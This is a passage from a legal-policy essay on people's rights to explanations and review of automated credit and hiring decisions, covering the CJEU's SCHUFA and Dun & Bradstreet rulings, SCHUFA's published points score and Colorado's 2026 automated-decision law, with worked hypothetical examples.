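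In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU closed this gap by interpreting "decision" broadly. Producing a score counts as a solely automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, even if nobody complains. The CJEU held that if the exception is a national law, that law must make scorers minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects, and must give people the rights listed in Article 22(3). The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German law of the time, which regulated how companies use scores but not how bureaus produce them.

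OQ can thus take her objection to SCHUFA, the company that can find a mistake in the calculation. But SCHUFA cannot lend her money. If it raises her score after a review, she, like Dana, still needs the lender to reconsider her application.

A borrower also cannot tell whether the ruling covers her. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about banks. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores plainly draws strongly on the score. A bank that refuses 60 of every 100 because its staff also study income and savings might not, and an applicant cannot know which kind of bank she has applied to. The German consumer federation vzbv notes that nobody has yet defined in general terms when a score's influence is decisive.

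In the Datenschutzkonferenz's joint recommendations, *Handlungsempfehlungen Verbesserung des Datenschutzes bei Scoringverfahren*, Germany's data protection authorities demand detailed information from scorers and from the companies using scores, whether or not the decision is solely automated. Their position is close to the Austrian reading, which Metikoš prefers to the Amsterdam court's.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

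In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, CK, for only €10 a month. The credit scorer Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the credit scorer, Dun & Bradstreet, to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company had already told her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more. In 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found the information insufficient. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but it refused, although Dun & Bradstreet had told her nothing more since the ruling.

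The information CK did receive showed that she had very good credit. If this was true, the phone company had no reason to refuse her. The Vienna court that heard her next challenge saw clear signs that the information did not match the assessment actually used. It appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

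The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

### Why a formula is not an explanation

The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person subject to a solely automated decision has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. This settles much of the scholarly dispute over whether such a right exists only in the GDPR's preamble. The judges found it in the right of access, Article 15(1)(h), reasoning that a person cannot properly express her point of view or contest a decision before she understands the reasons for it.

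The scorer must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person it scored can understand which of her data it used and how. It must do so concisely and in plain language, even if the calculation is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

An invented formula shows why. Suppose that Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK this:

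*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(1.2 + 0.03*a* − 0.8*b* − 0.5*c*))

Here *p* is the estimated probability that she will pay, *a* is her age, *b* is 1 if she lives in certain districts and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the number of companies that have recently asked about her credit. If she is 30, lives in one of those districts and has had three inquiries, *p* is about 0.45. If she lived outside those districts, it would be about 0.65. If the phone company requires 0.6, she loses the contract because of her address. Few customers could work this out from the formula, but anyone can understand "You would have got the contract if you had lived in another district."

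The CJEU suggested this sort of explanation when it said that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. CK would also have succeeded with one inquiry instead of three, but a scorer should not be free to tell her only that and omit the district.

The CJEU held that if Dun & Bradstreet had sent the phone company a different assessment from the favourable one it showed CK, she could obtain it under her right of access to personal data. She could also demand an explanation of why the two differed. This is the most practical part of the judgment for anyone who suspects that an explanation is untrue, because even a clear explanation is useless if it describes a score that nobody used.

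The judges did not require that every customer receive everything on the expert's list. CK has a right to a true explanation, but the judgment does not entitle her to the means to recalculate the score herself. Unless someone else checks the score, she is in much the same position as Ruth in Houston.

### Showing trade secrets to a judge

If a credit scorer believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, the CJEU requires it to give the material to the regulator or court handling the case. That body weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access when it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a country to fix the result of that weighing in advance.

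In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet might give the Vienna court its formula and the list of other customers' scores. The court's expert could recalculate her score, confirm that the same formula produced the others, and report whether the company's explanation was true. CK would learn which of her data lowered her score and by how much, but she would not see the formula or anyone else's record.

This is a better compromise than the one over SAS's secrets in Houston. It lets the company keep using the score and still gives an independent person a chance to test it. But CK has to trust the authority, and authorities do not always press companies hard. Hesse's commissioner had accepted SCHUFA's secrecy without requiring it to tell OQ more. OQ applied for her loan in July 2018 and won her case in November 2025.

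### What the Wiesbaden court ordered

The judgment that ended this wait is 137 pages long. PPC Land reports that OQ had sought €5,000 from TeamBank, which offers instalment loans under the name EasyCredit. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". OQ had no negative entries and had kept up with her mortgage.

The court found that TeamBank relied on the score enough for Article 22 to apply, although the bank argued that the score was only one of several factors it considered, along with income and existing debts. SCHUFA had built a special scorecard for EasyCredit, because EasyCredit borrowers default more often than ordinary bank customers, and TeamBank requested that score for every application. A bank that has a score built for its own borrowers will find it difficult to argue that the score matters little. The ruling helps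 borrowers at such banks, but may not help those whose bank buys a standard score and weighs it carefully.

SCHUFA must now tell OQ which of her data it used, why they help to predict repayment, and whether her neighbourhood affected the result. It must rank the factors from most to least influential and explain how changes in them would have altered the score. It must also explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk. The ranking usefully adds to the CJEU's suggestion because it makes it harder for SCHUFA to mention a minor factor and leave out a major one.

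According to PPC Land, the court ruled that SCHUFA need not reveal its formula, the exact weights, the make-up of the groups with which it compares people, or how those groups repaid in the past. Hesse's commissioner must act against SCHUFA but may choose how, and the court allowed an appeal.

Austrian decisions have moved in the same direction. PPC Land also reports that in August 2025 the Federal Administrative Court required another credit bureau, KSV1870, to explain the procedure it had actually applied.

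### Adding up a score at home

SCHUFA had announced its new score in April 2025 and was about to publish the calculation in full. The Wiesbaden judges therefore saw no good reason for the company to withhold the old calculation from OQ.

SCHUFA's old system could draw on more than 250 factors. The new one uses twelve criteria and a scale from 100 to 999. Consumers receive a published number of points for each criterion, and their score is the sum. The maximum points for the twelve criteria add up to 999. SCHUFA says consumers and companies see the same score for the first time.

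Suppose Lena, a tenant in Leipzig, wants to check her score. The table uses the criteria from Jäger's *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (2026) and the intermediate values from SCHUFA's pages.

| Criterion | Possible points | Lena's record at SCHUFA | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Ten years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | No credit card | 24 |
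| Time at current address | 0–94 | Five months | 0 |
| Age of newest flexible credit line | 0–36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Account and card inquiries or openings, past year | 0–117 | One | 82 |
| Inquiries by other companies, past year | 0–99 | Three | 40 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past year | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Instalment loan status | 0–19 | No loan | 9 |
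| Property loan or guarantee | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Confirmed | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **669** |

According to Expatica, a score below 642 is "sufficient", 642 to 708 is "acceptable", 709 to 775 is "good", and 776 or higher is "outstanding". Lena's score is therefore "acceptable", which means a slightly higher risk of default.

One line of the table is wrong. Lena has lived in her flat for eleven years, but when a shop misspelt her street name five months ago, SCHUFA recorded a move. SCHUFA gives 63 points for an address from the tenth year, and no more until the fifteenth. Correcting the entry would raise her score to 732, which is good. She can find the mistake and work out its effect without an expert, a lawyer or a court.

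A more serious error would be just as easy to trace. According to SCHUFA, a newly settled default earns 100 points instead of 264, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. If SCHUFA wrongly added someone else's newly settled debt to Lena's file, she would lose 164 points. While a default remains open, the company calculates no score and tells lenders only that the default exists.

The CJEU rejected a complex formula as an explanation, but this formula is short enough to serve as one. Lena does not need to be told separately what would have changed the result, because she can use the formula to test any change herself.

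### The score a lender actually used

Lena may, however, have checked a number her bank never saw. SCHUFA says that about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores now use the new one, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expects about 50% of customers and 25 of the largest 100 to use it by the end of 2026. These figures count shops and other businesses as well as lenders, so they do not show what share of lenders use the new score. Jäger writes that banks will not apply it until 2028, but SCHUFA lists banks among its current users. Companies have until the end of 2028 to switch, and banks generally need their supervisor's approval to do so.

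Until then, a bank may refuse Lena on the basis of an older score that she cannot add up herself. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia, whom Jäger interviewed, criticises the new procedure because people cannot tell which score a company is using. The refusal letter should name the score and its version. Otherwise Lena might correct her address, see her score rise to 732 and never learn why the bank still refuses her.

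She also doesn't know where the bank sets its threshold. Her corrected score would pass a threshold of 700 but not one of 750. SCHUFA tells consumers that each company decides for itself whether to enter into a contract. That is true of the threshold, but since the CJEU's ruling SCHUFA can no longer use it as a reason not to explain the score.

### What people could not change

The new score drew many complaints in its first months. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) analyses cases that people brought to German consumer advice centres between March and May. The centres select particularly striking cases, so the analysis does not show how common the problems are, but it does show what a published table leaves unresolved.

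Some people complained about trying to get errors corrected. One man asked SCHUFA to correct the age of his address, the same mistake as Lena's. The company would do so only if he produced a certificate of registration, which he would have to pay for, and it did not tell him where the wrong date had come from. Another person asked for information and a correction and had received no reply a month later. SCHUFA can fairly ask for proof, since it cannot accept everyone's word about their own file. But it should also question whoever supplied the disputed date, and customers should not have to pay to have a wrong record corrected.

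Other people had correct records and objected to the criteria. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695, one class below "good". Even with every entry correct, his savings did not count, because none of the twelve criteria measures wealth or income. A lender can ask about savings separately, but a shop deciding whether to let him pay by invoice probably will not.

Several customers resented losing points for changing to a cheaper bank or provider. Some inquiries are also outside the customer's control. According to SCHUFA, each company decides whether to run a check, for instance because someone is a new customer or orders unusually often. Lena lost 59 of the 99 available points for three inquiries from outside banking, although she may only have bought three things online and paid on time.

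SCHUFA answers such complaints by saying that people with many inquiries or a recent change of address default more often on average. It has also made the rules milder. It counts several inquiries within 28 days as one, and says that inquiries now make up around 20% of the score, compared with 40% of the old bank score. The table supports the 20% figure, since the two inquiry criteria account for 216 of the 999 points. But Lena cannot use the table to argue that she is an exception.

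Many people were also upset that their rating had fallen overnight. SCHUFA reasonably answers that the percentage consumers had been checking for years was a general "basic score" that it never sent to companies. A fall from "outstanding" to "acceptable" therefore does not prove that lenders now think worse of someone.

A new German provision, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, may help. According to vzbv, it applies from November 2026 and sets requirements for transparency and for the data scorers may use, but people still have to enforce their individual rights under the GDPR. The federation wants lawmakers to settle, among other things, how to treat hardship cases and whether the rules cover every external credit score.

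### Does publishing the points invite gaming?

Credit scorers often object that people who know the rules will adapt to them without becoming more likely to pay. Uber made a similar argument about its fraud rules. SCHUFA's table is a good test of this objection because the company published it in full despite the risk.

Most of the points are hard to gain by a trick. People earn the largest group, for payment defaults, by paying what they owe. Another 244 points depend on how long someone has had an address, a bank contract and a credit card, which nobody can speed up. Suppose Lena, with her corrected score of 732, takes out a credit card because old cards earn up to 81 points. She immediately loses 24 points, because SCHUFA gives 24 for having no card and none for a card in its first six months. The application is also her second banking inquiry of the year, which takes off another 38. Her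 score falls to 670, and she gets 59 points for the card only after five years.

The number of inquiries is easier to manipulate. Lena can raise her score by keeping an expensive bank account instead of looking for a better one, although this makes her no more likely to repay a loan and, if anything, leaves her less money to do so. If enough people do this, the number of inquiries will also predict repayment less well. Some people in the vzbv report already felt forced to plan their contracts around the score. Gaming therefore partly harms the customers themselves, which is a reason to reconsider the criterion rather than hide it.

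Fraud detection is different. If a ride-hailing platform announced that three long detours in a week trigger a block, dishonest drivers would stop at two. The platform can reasonably keep that number from drivers and show it to the regulator, as long as it tells Karim which three trips it objects to. He can then point out that the bridge was closed, without needing to know the threshold.

### The lender's duty under the AI Act

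The two CJEU rulings mainly concern the company that calculates the score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies to the organisation that uses an AI system, which the Act calls the deployer. A person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The creditworthiness entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be solely automated, so Lena could use Article 86 even if a loan officer had seriously weighed her application. In that case, it is uncertain whether the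 GDPR's right would apply. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already give her the same right.

It is unclear whether the Act would cover SCHUFA's new score. The Act applies to AI systems, and a lender could argue that adding twelve published numbers is not AI. That argument would be harder to make about a bank's own model that combines the score with hundreds of other facts. If a bank finds one score for all industries too crude for its customers, as TeamBank found SCHUFA's ordinary bank score, it may rely more on its own model. The part of the decision that nobody can check would then move from the bureau to the bank, and a right against the bank would become more important.

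Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, including the one that defines them, to as late as December 2027. Article 86 depends on that definition, so if the rules are postponed, it is doubtful whether anyone could rely on the article before the new date.

### Main factors without error rates

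Together, these duties meet Ploug and Holm's requirements on data well, but they do much less to meet those on bias and performance. A borrower can see the entries, ask where they came from and learn which of them mattered most. With the new score, she can also calculate how many points an error added or removed. To understand the machine's role in the decision, she can now obtain an explanation from the scorer if the score was decisive, and Article 86 also requires the lender to describe what its software did.

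A hypothetical 22-year-old man has never missed a payment. He has had a bank account with an overdraft for four years and has lived at his current address for eight months. His identity is confirmed, he has no credit card or loans, and nobody has inquired about him in the past year. He scores 743, which is rated good. If he opens a second account while keeping the first, his score drops to 708, one point short of good. Jäger reports that SCHUFA says two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are rated good or outstanding, so his first score is not unusual.

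Length of history is a proxy for age in SCHUFA's score, much as the year of graduation was in Mobley's applications. SCHUFA says that age plays no part in the score, but a 22-year-old who opened his first account at 18 cannot have had it for twenty years, or a credit card for fifteen. Those two criteria alone put him at least 68 points below the maximum.

This may be unfair to young people, or they may default more often. Repayment records could show which is true, but the points cannot. Suppose 1,000 people under 25 and 1,000 people over 50 all score between 700 and 710, and 20 of the younger group later default, compared with 40 of the older. The younger people are then safer than their scores suggest, and a lender that uses a single threshold rejects too many of them. If the default numbers were reversed, the scores would make the younger people look safer than they are. SCHUFA is well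 placed to run this comparison because it holds people's dates of birth, which the plaintiffs suing Workday did not have.

The CJEU held that a national law permitting automated credit scoring must require the scorer to use appropriate statistical methods and prevent discriminatory effects. A regulator can demand to see the evidence, but neither ruling gives the borrower a right to the results of bias tests. The Wiesbaden court expressly let SCHUFA withhold the make-up and repayment history of its comparison groups, which an outsider would need to test the score for bias.

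Lena now receives less information about performance than OQ did. OQ's score of 85.96% was an estimate of how likely she was to pay. If such estimates were accurate, about 14 of every 100 people with OQ's score would have failed to pay, and OQ could have asked whether that was true. SCHUFA dropped percentages from the new score for clarity. Lena can work out exactly why she has 669 points, but not whether 2 or 12 of every 100 people with that score default.

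SCHUFA could publish the actual default rate for each score class every year, broken down by age group. It has already revealed the formula, so these rates would give competitors little to copy.

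## What Colorado's 2026 law requires of decision-makers

OQ spent seven years establishing what SCHUFA had to tell her about one refused loan. Colorado has now put similar duties into a statute that covers lending, hiring, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential government services. The statute is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will let people ask for their data, have errors corrected and request human review when software helped to make a decision that went against them. They will not be able to sue under the statute if the company ignores them.

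### From preventing bias to informing people

Colorado's first law on the subject, SB 24-205 of 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 but never did. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement in April. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. According to Davis Polk (2026), the new Act drops the duty of reasonable care and the mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments that would have made companies look for bias before anyone complained.

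The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* leaves existing anti-discrimination laws in force and divides liability under them between the vendor and the employer according to fault. It also voids contract terms that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. But the new Act does not require employers to test their hiring software for bias, and someone in Mobley's position would still have to find the evidence himself.

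The legislature left many details to the attorney general. The attorney general's Department of Law published draft rules in August and a revised draft in October. It adopted the rules on 19 November, and they become final 20 days after publication, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The adopted rules may differ from the October draft.

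### One rejected applicant

Suppose Nora, a bookkeeper in Denver, applies for a job in January 2027. Software ranks the 300 applicants, and the hiring manager interviews the top 20. Nora ranks 140th. She has fourteen years of experience, but the software misread her résumé and recorded four.

Before using the software, the employer must clearly tell applicants that it will use it and how they can find out more. A prominent link beside the application form is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting Nora, the employer must send her a plain-language account of the decision and the software's role in it. The account must also explain her rights and how to request the software's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data it used. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the October draft also requires the employer to describe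 what any human reviewers did, and to say whether the software rejected her automatically or had incomplete information.

The Act does not expressly require the employer to say why Nora ranked 140th. The first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required the "principal reasons". An employer could not have met this duty by citing its internal standards, but "length of employment" would have been specific enough. The October draft removed the separate duty to give reasons, although "principal reasons" still appears in some of its examples. The change matters to Nora because "length of employment" would have puzzled her, given her fourteen years' experience, and led her to look for a mistake. She cannot work out the cause from her rank alone.

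She can still find the error by asking for her data. The October draft counts a person's final score and rank as personal data, so she should receive them along with the entry "4 years". She can have the entry corrected, but she cannot demand that her rank be corrected, because the Act exempts opinions, predictions, scores and "protected evaluations". She could therefore remain in 140th place even after the entry is corrected.

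She therefore also needs the last right, to human review and reconsideration. The employer must appoint a trained reviewer with authority to change the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence rather than simply default to the software's output, and must know what the output is for, its main limitations, and which factors mainly produced it. The August draft defined reconsideration as repeating the decision process with the corrected data and sending the person the result. Dana's lender had no such duty after her credit bureau deleted the false debt. If the adopted rules keep this definition, it will be one of the most useful parts of the Colorado scheme.

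It may still come too late for Nora. The employer has 30 days to send its account and, under the October draft, 45 days to answer her request for data. If she replies at once and asks for correction and review together, it has another 45 days:

30 + 45 + 45 = 120 days

The job will probably be gone after four months. The August draft asked companies to suspend an adverse outcome "where possible" during a review, but few employers can hold a vacancy open that long. Employers could easily save time by attaching the applicant's data to the first account of the decision, since the software has already processed that data.

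### When software "materially influences" a decision

These duties apply only if the software "materially influences" the decision. Under the Act's definition, the output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people or by narrowing the options. This covers much more than Article 22 of the GDPR, because the decision need not be solely automated. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that a company is not exempt merely because a person reviews every output.

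A company can avoid the law's requirements if a person really decides independently. The October draft presumes that the output materially influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw a person's score or rank, or used it to filter what he saw, and the decision agreed with it. The company can rebut this by showing, among other things, that he independently analysed substantial primary evidence and had the expertise and authority to decide otherwise. Internal instructions telling staff to treat the output as authoritative weaken its case. Nora's employer would struggle to rebut the presumption because its manager never read her résumé. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives an almost identical example of hiring by rank and concludes that the adopted rules may well cover it.

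Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often reach the same conclusion as an accurate tool. The point about agreement is right, because agreement on a rejection is weak evidence of influence when most applicants fail. If the manager ignored the ranking and picked 20 of the 300 applicants by lot, he would still reject, on average, 280/300, or about 93%, of the people whom the software placed outside the top 20.

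But agreement alone does not trigger the presumption. The manager must also have seen the output or used it as a filter. The employer can then produce evidence of how the manager worked, which Nora cannot. BSA, a software industry group, wanted the rules to cover only factors that a company relies on and that change the outcome. That test would be reasonable if anyone knew what the manager would have done without the ranking. An employer that wants to stay outside the Act would do better to have the manager read the applications and record his view before he sees any score.

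Even with the presumption, a company that decides its software has no material influence will not send the notice or the account, so applicants may never know there was anything to dispute. Only an investigation by the attorney general would test the company's judgement.

### When review is "commercially reasonable"

The Act requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that does not apply to the notice, the 30-day account or the right to correct data. The October draft lists factors for deciding whether review is reasonable, including the harm to the person and whether it can be reversed, the value of the available evidence, the cost of a review, and the company's size and supply of qualified reviewers. It presumes that review is reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need such as food, shelter or required medical care. A rejected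 job application would rarely meet that standard. Under the adopted rules, a company must justify any refusal of review with specific evidence.

The staff time that reviews take is a weaker excuse for refusing them than it may seem, because only people who ask get one. If 28 of the 280 applicants rejected with Nora ask, and each review takes 20 minutes, the employer needs a little over nine hours. A national retailer that rejects 30,000 people and receives 3,000 requests would need 1,000 hours, but spending five minutes reading each of the 30,000 applications would have taken 2,500. A company that saved that much time by using software can usually spare some of it to review contested decisions. A small firm with one specialist vacancy and nobody else qualified to judge the applicants has a better claim to an exemption.

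The phrase "the extent" also allows a company to offer a narrower review. In an example from the August draft, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, then confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. This check could detect a malfunction, but not a badly chosen threshold or a customer whose circumstances make the score misleading. It also fits poorly with the Act, which defines meaningful review as considering relevant primary evidence.

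### The Act and the thirteen items

The table compares what a rejected applicant can learn in Colorado with the thirteen items that Ploug and Holm would give a patient. "Partly" includes items that depend on the October draft.

| No. | Information | In Colorado | What the applicant gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Types of personal data used | Required | Types and categories, on request |
| 2 | Sources of those data | Required | Sources, on request, if the vendor has supplied what the employer needs |
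| 3 | Training data | Absent | Nothing; the vendor describes the categories to the employer |
| 4 | Who labelled the training data | Absent | Nothing |
| 5 | Tests for bias | Absent | Nothing |
| 6 | How well the system performs | Absent | Nothing; the vendor tells the employer about known limitations |
| 7 | How the developer measured this | Absent | Nothing |
| 8 | Key inputs behind the result | Partly | Her own data, but not which of them mattered most |
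| 9 | Alternatives and their probabilities | Partly | Her own score or rank, but no alternatives |
| 10 | What would lead to reconsideration | Partly | How to ask for correction and review, but not what evidence would change the result |
| 11 | What the software did | Required | A plain-language description of its role |
| 12 | What people did | Partly | A description of any human reviewers' role, under the October draft |
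| 13 | Who is responsible | Partly | The names of the employer and, on request, the developer, but not how they share responsibility |

The five missing items are the three on bias and the two on overall performance. Nora can discover that the software misread her experience, but if it had read her résumé correctly but ranked older bookkeepers too low, nothing she receives would show that. The Act also provides for correction and reconsideration, which are not among the thirteen items.

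The employer may also withhold trade secrets, provided it tells her that it is doing so.

### What vendors must give employers

An employer often cannot explain software it bought from someone else. The Act therefore requires the developer to give each deployer, the company that uses its product, the following:

- a statement of the intended uses and of known harmful or inappropriate ones;
- the categories of data used in training, as far as the developer knows them;
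- known limitations and risks, and when not to use the product;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- whatever the deployer reasonably needs for its disclosures to people like Nora.

The developer must also report material updates. These duties apply only if the developer sold the product for such decisions or otherwise intended it for them. The developer may protect trade secrets but must tell the deployer if it withholds information needed for the disclosures. Under the October draft, a company that builds another firm's software into its own product must pass on the original documentation.

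A vendor could comply with all this without comparing its results by age or race. The duty to disclose known limitations should cover any gap a vendor has found, but not one it never looked for, so vendors have an incentive not to look. The 2024 law's impact assessments would have weakened that incentive.

Both companies must keep records for at least three years, but only those "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance". The Act gives version numbers and change logs as examples. It does not expressly require an employer to keep Nora's score or the data behind it, though she would struggle to contest her rejection without them. The August draft required a written record of each human review, including the evidence available to the reviewer and the reviewer's reasons for upholding or changing the decision. In the Amsterdam case, Uber lacked convincing evidence of this kind.

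### Whom the Act leaves out

This Act would do little for many people who have good reasons to contest a decision. Hospitals and health insurers subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt from the Act's main duties except when they make employment decisions. A Colorado hospital would owe Eva only a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, and an insurer like Helen's would not owe her even the 30-day account. Other insurers count as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate law on insurers' use of algorithms.

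The Act probably wouldn't cover Karim either, because it applies to work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, and many drivers are self-employed. Its exclusion for fraud prevention might also rule out his complaint. A public school teacher like Ruth would have a different problem, because the Department says in its October cover letter that the Act does not apply to state and local governments. This is surprising, since the Act's list of covered fields includes essential government services.

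The law covers Dana's lender, which may use the notice it already sends under federal credit law if it adds what Colorado requires. The adopted rules also expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection.

### Three other ways to draw the line

California's privacy regulations apply to fewer decisions but require more explanation. Mondaq's *California Leads The Way In Consumer-Facing AI Regulation* explains that they cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. If Nora's manager had read her résumé alongside her rank and been free to interview her anyway, California's rules would not apply, while Colorado's probably would. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two thresholds "vastly different".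 Businesses must comply with both sets of rules from 1 January 2027.

Where the California regulations apply, the business must assess the risks beforehand and describe the system's logic to people who ask about a decision. It must also let people opt out of the automated decision, unless it lets them appeal to a human with authority to overturn the result. An appeal would be more useful than an opt-out to Nora, who had no reason to distrust the software until it misread her résumé.

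California's SB 947, as introduced in 2026, would prevent employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but would do nothing for job applicants. A person would have to check the software's output against other evidence before the decision, which makes sense when a mistake could leave someone without their job.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, permits more solely automated decisions, though it keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health data. For other significant decisions, the company must inform people and offer much the same safeguards as Article 22(3) of the GDPR, including human intervention on request. These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the original decision, so the British Act covers fewer cases than Colorado's. But a British applicant who is covered has a right to human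 intervention even if it is not commercially reasonable, and she can go to court over a breach of data protection law.

### Cost, scope and secrecy

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for more time at the October hearing. Crenshaw wanted at least twelve months after publication of the final rules and complained that the Department had not estimated what compliance would cost. The request for more time is fair, since companies cannot finish building a procedure before they know the deadlines and contents. The Department had said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but that statement does not bind it.

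Crenshaw's objections to the contents are more mixed. The October draft requires companies to identify their data sources by name, including the sources a data broker used. Crenshaw wants categories such as "consumer reporting agencies" to be enough, and argues that tracing every source further back may be impossible. The second point is somewhat persuasive, but Dana could not have known from a category which of three bureaus to write to, so the company should at least name whoever supplied the data directly.

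The Chamber also wants companies to disclose the data behind a score but not the score itself, because people could use scores to work out how a model operates. One applicant's score reveals very little about a model with many inputs, although thousands of scores together might reveal more. SCHUFA has published its entire calculation.

The Chamber asks the Department to exclude tools that apply fixed human rules, such as eligibility thresholds, because they exercise no discretion. This would exempt some harmless calculations from the Act, but also an age limit like the one the EEOC accused iTutorGroup of using. A company can explain a simple rule more easily than a complex model, so there is less reason to excuse it from doing so.

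Consumer groups wanted stricter rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the child-protection group Fairplay, and testified at the hearing. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can challenge it. Thornhill proposes reasons specific to each decision and records of what reviewers considered. Nora's case supports this, because her right to review is much more useful if she knows the employer thought she had four years of experience.

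### Who can enforce it

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's duties to disclose, correct and review. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the office must notify the company and give it 60 days to do so, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This rule expires on 1 January 2030. From January 2028, the attorney general must also report each year on the cases brought and the periods offered to fix violations.

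The Act creates no new right to sue. Businesses have an understandable reason to prefer this, since one defective sentence in a notice to 30,000 applicants could otherwise lead to an enormous class action even if it harmed few of them. But the legislature gave the Department only $46,190 for the fiscal year in which the Act takes effect, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time post. With so little extra staff, the Department is unlikely to pursue one bookkeeper's unanswered request. The legislature could have let individuals ask a court to order the disclosure or review they were denied, but not award damages. That would have helped Nora while limiting the cost of a technical mistake. The attorney general cannot add such a right through rules, because the Act reserves enforcement to him.

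Nora keeps any claim she has under other laws. If she believes the software disadvantaged her because of her age or sex, she can sue for discrimination, and the employer cannot defend itself by showing that it complied with the new Act. She may have no claim if the software misread her résumé but there is no sign of discrimination.

### What the federal court has suspended

The AI company xAI challenged Colorado's legislation in federal court in *xAI v. Weiser*. A court order bars even the attorney general from enforcing the Act until 14 days after the court rules on a motion from xAI to block it. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion, which gives it until 17 December 2026, but it may decide not to file.

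The order restricts enforcement but does not postpone the Act, so companies' duties are still due to begin on 1 January. Nora's employer could have a legal duty to answer her in January that nobody can enforce. If the court later upholds the Act, the attorney general might pursue violations from before the ruling, so ignoring such requests is risky. The order does not stop lawsuits under existing discrimination or credit reporting laws.

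## When an explanation helps to overturn a refused loan

In Colorado, Nora can ask for a review of her rejection without learning why she ranked 140th. A borrower in the EU can often get the reasons for her credit score, but reasons alone do not overturn a refusal. Clara, the woman in the earlier example, applied to an online lender for €10,000. The lender recorded her income as €24,000 instead of €42,000. Its model put her probability of repaying at 0.85, and the lender refused her because it requires more than 0.9.

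### The case for counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) makes the best-known argument that an explanation would help Clara. It appeared about six months before the GDPR began to apply, and proposed giving a refused borrower a counterfactual explanation, for example that she would have got the loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000 and everything else had been the same.

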